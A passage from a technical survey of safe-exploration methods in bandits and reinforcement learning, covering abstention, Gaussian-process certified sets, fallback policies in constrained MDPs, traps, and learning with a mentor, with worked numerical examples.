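which is at least the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2. Both grow linearly with T. Since the average over the two cases cannot exceed the worse one, every learner has linear regret in at least one of them. With L = 1 and 10,000 patients, the minimum is about 5,000. (The last line of the published proof multiplies by a factor that can be zero, but the weighted average above gives the stated result.)

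### An algorithm that learns when to abstain

Between these extremes, some patients are typical enough for the learner to take a risk. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into cubic bins of side length w = T^(−1/(n+2)) and treats the patients in each bin as alike.

For each bin, the algorithm records the number of commitments k and their average reward. It stops committing in the bin once

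average reward + γ(k) + L√n × w < 0,

where γ(k) is a margin for chance that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The last term covers the differences between patients in the same bin. Until the sum becomes negative, the algorithm commits whenever a patient falls into that bin.

The ball in effect restores the bounded-loss assumption. Inside it, a patient's distance is at most slightly more than ln T, so committing once cannot lose much more than L ln T on average, which is about 9.2 for L = 1 and 10,000 patients. The algorithm never commits outside the ball, where losses could be unlimited, and each abstention gives up at most 1.

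Within the ball, the algorithm optimistically treats a bin as good until the results show otherwise, even near the edge, where the first patient might lose 9. It needs fewer harmful trials to rule out a worse bin. If the noise has σ = 1, about 5 commitments are enough to rule out a bin with a mean reward of −8, whereas a mean of −1 can require about 330.

Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most of order

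(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T).

The first term is the regret inside the ball. A clearly harmful bin adds regret of order 1/w before the algorithm rules it out. The number of bins is proportional to 1/wⁿ, so together they add about 1/w^(n+1), up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm may never rule out a bin whose mean is only slightly negative, but each commitment there loses only order w, so these losses total at most about wT. Setting wT equal to 1/w^(n+1) gives the chosen bin size and the rate T^((n+1)/(n+2)).

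The rate worsens with each additional measurement. The last column of the table shows when the first term falls below T, the most a learner could lose by always abstaining. This column omits constants and sets L + σ² to 1.

| Measurements per patient | Growth rate, without logarithms | Bins for 10,000 patients | Rounds before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(2/3) | About 400 | 24 million |
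| 2 | T^(3/4) | About 27,000 | 10²⁰ |
| 3 | T^(4/5) | About 820,000 | 10³⁹ |

With two measurements, there are already more bins than patients. The algorithm learns about each bin separately and ignores bad results in neighbouring bins, even though the Lipschitz assumption implies that their rewards are similar. Liaw and Plaut suggest using this similarity, and also extending the ball around bins that have proved good.

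The second term covers patients outside the ball. For any fixed distribution, their share approaches zero as T grows, so the average regret per round does too. If distances follow a normal distribution with variance 5, fewer than one in 10,000 patients falls outside the ball when T = 10,000. Under the Cauchy distribution, the share is 6.9% at the same T. It falls to 4.6% when T is a million and 2.3% when T is a trillion, so squaring T only halves the share. In the second impossibility theorem, every patient is outside the ball and the term equals T.

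Liaw and Plaut ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, with one measurement x per patient drawn from a normal or Cauchy distribution. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and a standard upper-confidence-bound method without a trusted ball. When the treatment had a payoff of 1 for every patient, caution brought no benefit, and both learning algorithms did well. When the payoff was 1 − |x|, committing was right only for patients within distance 1 of zero. The standard method still did well with normally distributed measurements, because extreme values were rare. With Cauchy-distributed measurements its regret was very large, whereas the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. Liaw and Plaut found no earlier risk-sensitive algorithm they could compare directly with theirs, so the simulations show only that a cautious algorithm does better than incautious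 ones when extreme inputs are common.

### What the abstention guarantee assumes

The algorithm depends on a safe fallback that incurs no loss. A hospital can decline to use a new drug, but a self-driving car on a motorway cannot simply do nothing. If abstaining might be harmful, the learner needs to know when, but it has no way to find out in this model.

The designer also has to supply the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the reward can fall. The radius of the ball does not depend on L, but the possible loss inside it does, so the designer needs L to know whether the ball is safe. With L = 1,000 and 10,000 patients, a single commitment near the edge could lose about 9,200, nearly as much as the other rounds could gain. The learner cannot measure L by trying ever more unusual patients, because it has to avoid those trials.

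Some dangers are not gradual. If an allergy makes the drug deadly and none of the measurements detects allergies, a patient who will die may have the same measurements as one who will recover, and the algorithm would treat both. If the measurements do include the allergy but the reward drops suddenly at some threshold, no moderate value of L describes the drop.

The proof also requires the inputs to be independent draws from one distribution. If the hospital's patients gradually become more unusual, the share outside the ball may grow, and the results from earlier patients in a bin may no longer describe later ones. The algorithm requires the noise level σ and the number of rounds T, although it can handle an unknown T by restarting with a longer horizon each time.

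Liaw and Plaut acknowledge a further limit of the model, which is that no fixed loss is catastrophic at every horizon. In a run of T rounds, a loss of T in a single round counts as irreparable because it makes regret linear, but the same loss becomes negligible in a long enough run. For example, a loss of one million is catastrophic over a million rounds but averages only one millionth per round over a trillion.

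The algorithm follows the same logic, because its ball grows with the length of the run. Suppose L = 1 and a death counts as a loss of 20. With 10,000 patients, the ball has a radius of 9.2 and the algorithm never risks a death. Beyond about 485 million patients, the radius exceeds 20 and the algorithm may treat someone whom the treatment will kill. A death still counts as a loss of 20, but the longer run leaves more reward to offset it. Liaw and Plaut suggest traps as an alternative model, since a longer run does not make a trap any less serious.

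## Exploring from a known safe starting point

Unlike Liaw and Plaut's learner, some learners cannot abstain, but they may still know one action or policy that is safe. Such a learner can start there and try other actions only once it can show that they are safe too. It has to predict their effects from earlier results, which requires some knowledge of how the effects of different actions are related. If that knowledge is wrong, the safety guarantee fails.

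### Modelling the constraint

Suppose a hospital gives its patients two drugs and must choose how many hours to leave between them. The first drug produces a by-product that builds up in the blood and then clears, and the second drug is dangerous while the by-product's level is high. Let f(x) be the safety margin for a gap of x hours, so a gap is safe if f(x) is at least 0. A blood test measures the margin in each patient, with some noise. At the start, the hospital knows only that a gap of 2 hours is safe.

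The true margin in this example, for gaps of 0 to 12 hours, is

f(x) = |x − 6|/2 − 1.

Gaps of up to 4 hours or at least 8 hours are therefore safe, and everything in between is unsafe.

The usual model for such an unknown function is a Gaussian process, in which the margins at any finite set of gaps have a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between the margins at two gaps. With a common kernel, this correlation is exp(−h²/(2ℓ²)) when the gaps differ by h hours, where the designer chooses ℓ. If ℓ is 2 hours, the correlation is 0.88 for a difference of one hour, 0.61 for two hours and 0.14 for four.

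After n tests, Bayes' rule gives a mean μ_n(x) and a standard deviation σ_n(x) for every gap, including gaps that no patient has tried. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, define the certified set as the starting point together with every x for which

μ_n(x) − βσ_n(x) ≥ 0.

The learner tests only points in this set.

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere, β is 2, and the first test, at a gap of 2 hours, shows a margin of 1 with negligible noise. If the margin at another gap has correlation r with this one, it now has mean r and standard deviation √(1 − r²), so the learner certifies that gap if r is at least 0.894. That covers gaps up to 57 minutes longer or shorter than 2 hours. If the measured margin had been only 0.1, the test would have certified just 6 minutes on either side, so the learner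 takes smaller steps as it gets closer to danger.

β determines how cautious the learner is. With β = 2, the true margin at a given gap has a 2.3% chance of falling below its lower limit, if the model is right. If 100 tests were all at the very edge of the certified set, we would expect about two to be unsafe. Bottero and colleagues use β = 2 in all their experiments and acknowledge that it protects each test separately, not the whole run.

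Protecting the whole run takes a larger β. For a single unknown function, the formula that Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) use in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* becomes

β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here δ is the acceptable probability of any failure, B is a limit on how irregular the function can be, and γ is the maximum information gain, defined two subsections below. With B = 2, γ = 20 and δ = 1%, β is about 9.2, and the first test certifies 13 minutes on either side instead of 57.

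The designer has to supply B and the kernel before the first test. Bottero and colleagues note that B is hard to estimate, so practitioners usually fix β at a constant. A wrong kernel can be worse than a small β. If the designer had set ℓ to 20 hours, the first test with β = 2 would have certified every gap up to about 11 hours, including the most dangerous one.

### Tests at the edge

A learner that only looks for reward may never enlarge the certified set. If the drugs work slightly better when given 2.5 hours apart than at any other certified gap, the learner will settle there, even if a gap of 3.5 hours is safe and much better. The learner also needs an incentive to run tests that might certify new points.

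Early methods tested the most uncertain certified point. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, concentrates on points near the edge of the certified set, where a good result could enlarge it. It finds these points using a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change. If the margin at x is at least m, every point within a distance of m/L of x is safe. SafeOpt tests the most uncertain of the points that could enlarge the set, and alternates these tests with the search for reward. A later version, StageOpt, finishes enlarging the set before optimising.

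In the drug example, the margin changes by 0.5 per hour. With L = 0.5, one precise test at 2 hours certifies everything up to 4 hours, the exact limit. With L = 1, the same test certifies only up to 3 hours. A test at 3 hours then shows a margin of 0.5 and extends the certified set to 3.5 hours, and each further test at the edge halves the remaining distance to 4. With L = 0.25, the first test certifies everything up to 6 hours, where the danger is greatest.

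The safety of the tests therefore depends on the designer's choice of L. Some later versions of SafeOpt certify points directly from the Gaussian process and use L only to choose tests. In these versions, a wrong L doesn't make tests unsafe, but it still wastes them. Bottero and colleagues show this with a margin that is large on one side of the starting point and approaches a small positive value on the other. When L was too low, StageOpt spent tests deep inside the safe region, and when L was too high, it soon found no points worth testing.

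### Maximum information gain and the number of tests

Russo and Van Roy's regret bound uses the fact that a learner cannot gain more information about the best action than the entropy of that action. A function with infinitely many values has no such finite limit. The maximum information gain replaces it with a limit that depends on the number of tests. For N tests it is

γ_N = max ½ ln det(I + K/v),

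where v is the variance of the noise, K is the N × N table of kernel values for the points tested, and the maximum is over all possible choices of those points. This is the most that N tests could reveal about the function.

A test at x provides ½ ln(1 + σ_n²(x)/v) nats. Suppose the certified set has stopped growing and the learner always tests its most uncertain point. As long as some point in the set has a variance above ε, each test provides more than ½ ln(1 + ε/v) nats. By the chain rule, the total over N tests cannot exceed γ_N, so the number of such tests satisfies

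N ≤ 2γ_N / ln(1 + ε/v).

If γ_N grows more slowly than N, this inequality eventually fails, and by then the learner has estimated the margin to the required accuracy throughout the certified set.

For example, suppose the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1 and the target is ε = 0.01. If the margin is the same at every gap, there is only one number to learn, γ_N is ½ ln(1 + N), and the bound is 651 tests, although 99 are enough. If there are 1,000 possible gaps with unrelated margins, the bound is 651,000. The bound for a smooth function lies in between, because one test also reduces the uncertainty at nearby points. Bottero and colleagues cite a proof that γ_N grows more slowly than N for commonly used kernels.

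### Choosing the most informative safe test

SafeOpt's rule measures uncertainty about the size of the margin, but the learner only needs to know whether the margin is positive. A point with an uncertain margin can still be almost certainly safe. Bottero and colleagues therefore measure information about safety directly. Let Ψ(z) be 1 if a point z is safe and 0 if it is not. The learner finds the pair of a certified point x and another point z for which testing x would provide the most information about Ψ(z), and then tests x.

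The exact calculation requires an average over all possible test results, which has no closed formula. They replace the entropy of Ψ(z) with the close approximation

ln 2 × exp(−(μ_n(z)/σ_n(z))² / (π ln 2)),

which has an exact average. The approximate entropy is ln 2 when the predicted margin is 0, and it falls towards zero as the learner becomes sure in either direction.

In the drug example, the learner's first test can only be of the 2-hour gap. If the noise variance is 0.01, that test provides about 0.35 nats of information about whether 3 hours is safe, 0.13 nats about 4 hours and 0.006 about 6 hours. With a noise variance of 1, the figure for 3 hours falls to 0.14. A rule based only on the learner's current uncertainty would give the precise and noisy tests the same score.

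The difference matters when some measurements are noisier than others. Bottero and colleagues tried their rule on problems with nine and ten adjustable settings, where half of the range was noisier than the other half. Their rule found better safe points than StageOpt, which stayed close to the start because the noisy points there remained uncertain. On 100 random two-dimensional problems with uniform noise, their rule certified at least as much of the range in 100 tests as every version of StageOpt they tried. A simpler rule that also avoids the Lipschitz constant did about as well.

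Their theorem shows that if the certified set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it falls below any chosen level after a number of tests that depends on γ_N. It does not show that the set will grow to include every point the learner could safely reach. SafeOpt's original analysis does show this, but it requires L to be known.

### A safe region the learner never finds

Suppose the two drugs work best 10 hours apart. A learner that starts at 2 hours never discovers this, even though the margin at 10 hours is 1, as high as at the starting point.

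If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, no test of a gap below 4 hours can certify a gap above 4 hours, however many patients the hospital treats. To certify a gap z above 4 hours from a safe gap x below 4 hours, the learner needs a margin of at least L(z − x) at x. But the margin is 0 at 4 hours, so the margin at x is at most L(4 − x), which is less than L(z − x).

A Gaussian process doesn't help here. The correlation between the margins at 4 and 10 hours is 0.011, so measuring the margin exactly at 4 hours reduces its standard deviation at 10 hours by less than 0.01%. The results from 0 to 4 hours also lie on a falling straight line, so they don't indicate that the margin recovers later.

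If the treatment earns 0.6 at 4 hours and 0.9 at 10 hours, the learner loses 0.3 per patient indefinitely, or 3,000 over 10,000 patients. Safe-expansion theorems don't count this loss because they compare the learner only with the best point it could have reached. Vignola and colleagues restrict the comparison in the same way for policies, since the safe policies may form several separate regions. If another hospital had safely given the drugs 10 hours apart, the learner could explore from there as well, which would solve the problem.

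### Mixing with a safe fallback policy

In a constrained MDP, the learner needs a safe policy rather than a single safe action. Suppose each patient visits a doctor four times, and each visit has a cost between 0 and 1 that measures harm. The expected total cost per patient must not exceed a limit c = 1. The hospital's current policy has an expected total cost of at most b = 0.8, so it is a safe fallback with a slack of s = c − b = 0.2.

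Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse an algorithm called S-OPS that explores from such a fallback. It first chooses a candidate policy optimistically, looking for high reward among the policies that could still satisfy the limit given the data so far. It then judges the candidate's safety pessimistically, by calculating the highest expected cost w that the data allow. If w is above the limit, the algorithm uses the fallback for the whole episode with probability

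λ = (w − c)/(w − b)

and the candidate otherwise. The expected cost is then at most λb + (1 − λ)w, which equals c.

If the candidate's cost might be as high as 3, the algorithm tries it on 9% of patients. That share would be 23% with a slack of 0.6 and 1% with a slack of 0.02. As the data accumulate, w, the upper bound on the candidate's cost, falls towards the true cost, and the algorithm can use a good candidate more often.

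This satisfies the limit in every episode only on average over the random choice of policy. A patient assigned the candidate policy may face an expected cost of 3, three times the limit. A hospital would need a stricter constraint to protect each patient regardless of which policy they are assigned.

### Why regret grows as the slack shrinks

Rearranging the formula for λ gives

λs = (1 − λ)(w − c).

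The left-hand side is the probability of using the fallback times its slack. The right-hand side is the probability of using the candidate times its possible excess cost. This excess comes from errors in the learner's estimates, which shrink each time the learner tries the candidate. Zuo and Stradi show that the right-hand sides sum to at most order √T over T episodes, so the expected number of episodes that use the fallback is of order √T/s. Each such episode can lose a fixed amount of reward, so regret is also of order √T/s.

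Earlier analyses had found a similar or worse dependence on the slack. In the table, s_max is the largest slack that any policy could achieve, which may be much larger than the fallback's. The last column uses 10,000 episodes, s = 0.01 and s_max = 0.5, and leaves out every other factor.

| Algorithm | Can rewards change arbitrarily between episodes? | Regret for slacks up to 1, without logarithms | Example |
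|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (2021) | No | √T/s + 1/s² | 20,000 |
| DOPE+ (2025) | No | √T/s + 1/s² | 20,000 |
| S-OPS, original analysis (2025) | Yes | √T/s² | 1,000,000 |
| S-OPS, Zuo and Stradi's analysis | Yes | √T/s | 10,000 |
| MA-OPS (2026) | Yes | √T/s_max + 1/(s × s_max) | 400 |

MA-OPS, Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm, first searches for a better fallback. It calculates an optimistic estimate of s_max, finds a policy that might achieve it, and tries that policy as often as the mixing rule allows. Once the policy's slack is provably at least half the optimistic estimate, MA-OPS adopts the policy as its new fallback and runs S-OPS. The original slack then affects only the length of the search, which does not grow with T.

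They also prove that no algorithm that stays safe in every episode can improve on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Suppose one of two promising actions satisfies the limit with slack s_max and the other exceeds it, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Until it finds out, it can give the two actions a combined probability of only about s/s_max. Each trial provides about s_max² nats of information, so an episode provides about s × s_max nats, and the learner needs about 1/(s × s_max) episodes to tell the actions apart. With s_max = 0.1, that is roughly 1,000 episodes if s is 0.01 and 10,000 if s is 0.001. A fallback that only just satisfies the limit therefore slows learning, because the learner can rarely try the informative actions.

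The other term, √T/s_max, arises when the best action's cost is either exactly at the limit or about 1/√T above it. T episodes are too few to distinguish these cases reliably, so a safe learner must keep taking a less rewarding action some of the time.

These rates describe how regret grows but give little information about runs of ordinary length. For example, with four visits, five conditions, ten treatments, s = 0.01 and s_max = 0.5, the full MA-OPS formula falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 68 million patients, even when its constants and logarithms are left out.

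### Allowing some violations

A learner without a fallback can still limit its total constraint violation. Zuo and Stradi cite a 2020 method by Efroni and colleagues whose regret and total violation are both of order √T. Safe episodes do not cancel unsafe ones in this total. For 10,000 patients, the total violation is of order 100, or 0.01 per patient on average, but most of it may fall on the first patients, when the learner knows least.

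Another algorithm, CV-OPS, also starts without a fallback and exceeds the limit while it searches for one. Its total excess is of order 1/s_max⁴, which does not grow with T. That factor is 16 when s_max is 0.5 and 160,000 when s_max is 0.05, so the bound is useful only when some policy stays well below the limit. Stradi and colleagues show that any algorithm whose total excess grows more slowly than √T must have regret of at least order √T/s_max.

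These methods suit constraints on quantities such as energy use, where a small overrun early on does little damage. They resemble the safe bandit algorithms that must try unsafe actions to learn which ones are unsafe, and they are unsuitable if a single violation would be catastrophic.

### From tables of states to robots

The algorithms above keep separate estimates for each state and action, which is impossible for a robot whose position and speed can take any value. *ActSafe*, by As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), instead uses a Gaussian process to model how the state changes. It starts with a set of policies known to be safe and calculates each policy's worst expected cost among all the models that fit the data. In the first stage, it picks the safe policy whose predicted path passes through the most uncertain states, so that the set of policies known to be safe grows quickly, and in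 the second stage it looks for reward.

If the model's assumptions hold, every policy that ActSafe runs satisfies the limit on expected cost with high probability. After enough episodes, ActSafe finds a policy within ε of the best one in the reachable set. The number of episodes needed depends on the maximum information gain and grows at least as fast as T⁶/ε², where T is now the number of steps in an episode. Doubling T therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by at least 64.

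In tests on two simulated balancing tasks, with ten exploratory episodes each, ActSafe incurred no safety costs. A version that planned with the average model and ignored its uncertainty incurred safety costs, as did a method with no safety constraint. Both achieved a higher final reward than ActSafe.

As and colleagues also built a version for robots that rely on camera images. It replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. In simulated navigation, this version broke the constraint much less than three earlier methods, although one of them earned slightly more reward. But the networks first needed 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, collected without enforcing safety. The results therefore concern safe improvement after a supervised start.

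### Falling back in the middle of an episode

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) proposes SOOPER, an algorithm that can switch to its fallback policy at any step. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy. If the sum reaches the limit, it switches to the fallback policy.

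Suppose a patient has accumulated a cost of 0.3 after two visits and the limit is 1. If a new treatment followed by the fallback could add another 0.5, the learner may try it, since the total would be 0.8. If it could add another 0.8, the total would be 1.1, so the learner uses the fallback. Unlike the random mixture, this rule takes into account the cost each patient has already accumulated.

The rule works only if the fallback can still recover when it takes over. Wendl and colleagues assume that from every state, the fallback's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. This assumption would fail for a cautious driver who is safe from a standing start but doesn't know how to recover from a skid.

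SOOPER trains its main policy in a simulation based on its current model. A simulated episode ends whenever the real system would switch to the fallback, and the learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the fallback's remaining reward. It therefore learns to avoid the switch when it can safely get more reward by continuing. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to expand what is known to be safe, so SOOPER needs no separate reward-free exploration stage.

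This design lets Wendl and colleagues bound the regret of the whole learning process, whereas ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy. Over N episodes, regret is at most of order Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ is a maximum information gain that grows slowly with N. The bound is again loose. If Γ is 20 and the regret per episode is at most 1, the bound becomes informative only after about 1.3 billion episodes, ignoring constants.

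SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks, with five random seeds per experiment. The fallback came from a simulator whose physics differed from those of the test environment. SOOPER satisfied the constraints in all five tasks, and in each it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did so. SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. It roughly doubled the reward of the original policy and satisfied the constraint throughout.

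### Checking a policy against sampled models

ActSafe and SOOPER both require computing the worst cost among infinitely many possible models, which they can only approximate in practice. SBSRL, an algorithm by Vignola and colleagues, instead draws M models from the prior and adjusts them as data arrive. It uses a policy only if the policy satisfies a slightly stricter cost limit in every one of these models. If at least one of them is close to the truth, the policy is also safe in the real environment.

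A randomly drawn model is unlikely to be close to the true dynamics, so the guarantee requires many draws. The number depends on how irregular the true dynamics may be, how close the best model has to be and how many quantities describe the state. With plausible values (B = 2, a failure probability of 1% and a closeness term of 3 in the theorem's formula), a state with two quantities needs about 100,000 models, and one with four needs about 2.2 billion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover such small samples.

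SBSRL also explores differently, by maximising reward subject to a minimum amount of uncertainty along the path. It therefore explores deliberately only if the most rewarding safe policy would yield too little information. When no safe policy meets this minimum, all of them are known well enough and SBSRL stops exploring. Reaching this point takes on the order of γ³/ε² episodes, where γ is the maximum information gain.

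Over five runs on the same two balancing tasks, SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. On one task, it also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe, which spends its first episodes on exploration alone. A version of SBSRL that checked only the average model violated the constraint on both tasks. On a real race car, SBSRL improved on a policy trained from earlier recordings and stayed within the limit on collision damage.

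The race-car experiments show that the approach works outside simulation, but they are weak evidence about rare failures because SOOPER had only five runs on the car and SBSRL three. Even if no run broke the constraint, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs with a violation would be 45% for SOOPER and 63% for SBSRL. Both experiments also used neural networks, whereas the proofs assume a model with reliable uncertainty estimates.

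### Protecting a baseline's reward

Some organisations have a baseline that earns a steady reward and care mainly about not falling far behind it. In a conservative bandit, the learner must at all times have earned at least a set fraction of what the baseline would have earned. If the standard treatment earns 0.5 per patient and the fraction is 90%, the learner must give it to nine patients before trying a new treatment on the tenth, because the new one might earn nothing. Over 10,000 patients, it can run 1,000 such trials, or more if the new treatment does well.

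The constraint thus allows a total shortfall of 500, and the allowed shortfall grows in proportion to the number of patients. The constraint also does not protect the tenth patient, because the other nine patients' results offset that patient's bad one.

Limiting the total shortfall to a constant, however long the run, is too strict if the learner sees only the results of the treatments it gives. Suppose the standard treatment always earns 0.5, the new one helps either 49% or 51% of patients, and the learner's expected shortfall must never exceed 5. If the new treatment is worse, each use loses 0.01 on average, so the learner can use it at most 500 times on average. Those trials provide only 0.4 nats of evidence about which case is true.

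By Pinsker's inequality, 0.4 nats can change the probability of any event by at most 0.45. If the new treatment is worse and the learner gives it to at most 500 of a million patients on average, the chance that it gives it to over half of them is less than 0.1%. If the new treatment is better, the learner therefore still has at least a 55% chance of giving it to no more than half. Its expected regret is then at least about 2,760, and this lower bound grows linearly with the length of the run if the allowed shortfall against the baseline stays constant.

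There are two ways around this result. The first is a baseline that already tries every action occasionally, so the learner can gather evidence without falling behind it. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) points out that an earlier bandit method by Müller and colleagues relies on this condition. The second is full information, which removes the need to explore.

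Hu and colleagues study the full-information setting. Their algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, divides its choices between the baseline and a standard learner that shifts weight towards actions with good records. The learner's share starts small and doubles only after some action has clearly outperformed the baseline. In the k-th phase, the expected shortfall is less than 2^(k−1), and completing the phase yields a gain of at least 2^(k−1) − 2. The gains from earlier phases therefore offset all but 2k − 1 of the possible loss in the k-th.

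If the standard learner performs worse than the algorithm allows for, the algorithm doubles the allowance and restarts. There are at most about ln T restarts, each with at most about ln T phases, so the total shortfall against the baseline is of order (ln T)². Regret against the best action is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and much lower if one action is consistently better than the rest. For T = 10,000 rounds, (ln T)² is about 85 and √T is 100, so the bound against the baseline is substantially tighter than the bound against the best action only in longer runs.

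In a test on daily share prices from 2015 to 2024, COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to its baseline, a market index fund, while the standard learner fell well behind. COMPASS-Hedge's guarantee requires full information, which an investor has because share prices show how every option performed. The guarantee does not apply to a hospital, which cannot see how a patient would have responded to a different treatment.

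## Environments with traps, and learning from a mentor

A learner that knows a safe policy can return to it whenever a new action looks too risky. Many learners have no such policy, and if the environment contains traps and never resets, a single bad trial can do permanent harm. Most regret bounds exclude this case by assumption. Kosoy's entropic bound, for example, has a no-traps condition. Without such an assumption, a learner that explores thoroughly enough to succeed in every environment will also enter the traps.

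### Why thorough exploration ends in a trap

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove this for learners that meet a fairly modest standard called asymptotic optimality. A learner meets this standard if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could still achieve from its current position. It can do so even after entering a trap.

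The proof first shows that such a learner must keep trying everything. Suppose it gives up on a treatment after 50 failures. In another possible environment, the first 50 uses fail in the same way, but after the 51st every reward is 1 forever. The learner sees the same results there as in the true environment, so it gives up in both and misses the perfect reward in the second. The same argument works for any number of failures and any sequence of actions. It requires that the true environment doesn't already offer a near-perfect reward forever, since the learner would then have nothing to miss.

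If each attempt at some action has at least a 1% chance of leading into a trap, the learner has at most a 50% chance of avoiding the trap over 69 attempts and at most a 1% chance over 459. Spacing the attempts further and further apart only delays the outcome. The learner can avoid the trap for good only if the trap becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call a learner "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, because a capable agent in the real world normally could.

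A slightly weaker version of the theorem applies to learners that approach the optimal value only on average over time, including a form of Thompson sampling for general environments.

A learner that maximises expected reward under its prior can avoid this fate because it may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a standard action always earns 0.5, while another earns 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on. The prior gives a 50% chance that the date never comes and a 25% chance that it has already passed, and each round counts 10% less than the one before. Trying the second action in the first round raises the expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.59. If the action fails again in round 100, the chance that it will ever work is below 1%. Another trial would then lower the expected average to 0.46 or less, so the learner stops. It may never find a better action as a result, but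 that is acceptable if a trial could be fatal.

### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) restricts the learner to policies that preserve its ability to return, and favours the ones that explore most. A rover, for example, may drive into a valley only if it can probably drive out again. The method works with most exploration bonuses, and in tests that included Martian terrain it explored better than classical methods. Its exploration may be suboptimal, since the best region may lie beyond a point of no return.

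An action can also do harm even if the learner can return afterwards. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore requires a safe next step and a safe way back. In a rover simulation on an area of 120 by 70 metres, this method explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of a crater. A version that ignored the way back soon had no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only for a way back classified every place as reachable.

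Both methods have to predict whether an action is reversible before the learner takes it. In the earlier two-state example, either treatment is equally likely to close the trial for good. A rule that requires a 99% chance of being able to return therefore excludes both, and the learner can do nothing. As an earlier section showed, a learner whose prior includes such traps may have to accept failure under some of its hypotheses. It can avoid this if it gets help from someone who knows which actions are reversible.

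### How a mentor changes the accounting

Suppose a mentor knows which treatment keeps the trial open. When the learner asks, the mentor chooses the treatment and the learner watches. One query reveals all 0.693 nats, and the expected regret over 10,000 rounds falls from 4,000 to zero. The learner gains the same information as it would without the mentor, but by making a query instead of taking a 50% chance of closing the trial.

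We must therefore track two totals, regret and queries. A learner that always asks does exactly as well as its mentor but never becomes independent. We want both totals to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

Cohen and colleagues' learner, Mentee, uses expected information gain to decide when to defer to a mentor. It has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. In each round, it calculates how much it expects to learn about both by letting the mentor act for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer.

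Both priors have finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn. Mentee would gain infinite information if the probability of deferring kept returning to some fixed positive level, so that probability must approach zero. By then Mentee can accurately predict the results of the mentor's policy, so it will detect if its own policy earns less. Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, although the theorem gives no rate.

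Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and each of three asymptotically optimal learners, including Thompson sampling. It deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. However, the guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration. Mentee can still enter a trap while acting on its own if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

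### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy gives a regret bound with an explicit rate for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. The learner starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which specifies both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. The learner knows the reward of each state.

As in Kosoy's analysis of environments without resets, the learner uses Thompson sampling and follows one sampled hypothesis for each block of b steps. It takes an action itself only if every hypothesis it still considers gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the current state. Otherwise it delegates, so the mentor acts and the learner observes the mentor's choice and the next state.

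This rule works because Kosoy assumes that, in every state, the mentor never takes an action that lowers the long-run value and takes an optimal action with a probability greater than some number ε. If ε is 20%, the mentor could be a doctor who never gives a fatal drug but chooses rather haphazardly among the others. No action that such a mentor might take can lead into a trap. The learner can also do much better than the mentor, because it only needs to see the best action occasionally.

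The learner drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. Otherwise a single far-fetched hypothesis could make it delegate indefinitely. Dropping hypotheses also guarantees that each delegation is informative. Suppose the learner delegates because it is unsure about the action it wants to take. Then hypotheses with a total probability of at least η imply that the mentor never takes this action, while others with a total probability of at least η imply that the mentor takes it more than ε of the time. Seeing what the mentor does helps the learner tell these two groups apart.

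Kosoy shows that each delegation provides at least

η × ln[1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)]

nats on average. The learner starts with ln N nats of uncertainty, so dividing ln N by this amount bounds the expected number of delegations. With ten hypotheses, ε = 20% and η = 1%, each delegation provides at least 0.00079 nats, and the limit is about 2,900 delegations.

A high threshold reduces the number of queries, but the learner may drop the true hypothesis and then has no protection from traps. The probability of dropping it is at most η(N − 1), or 9% in the example. Lowering η to 0.1% reduces this bound to 0.9% but raises the limit on delegations to about 29,000.

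Let T be the number of steps that matter under discounting and K the number of actions. The loss per step, averaged over the hypotheses, is then at most a constant times

ηN + t/b + √(b ln N/(ηT)) + (1/ε + K) × b ln N/(η²T).

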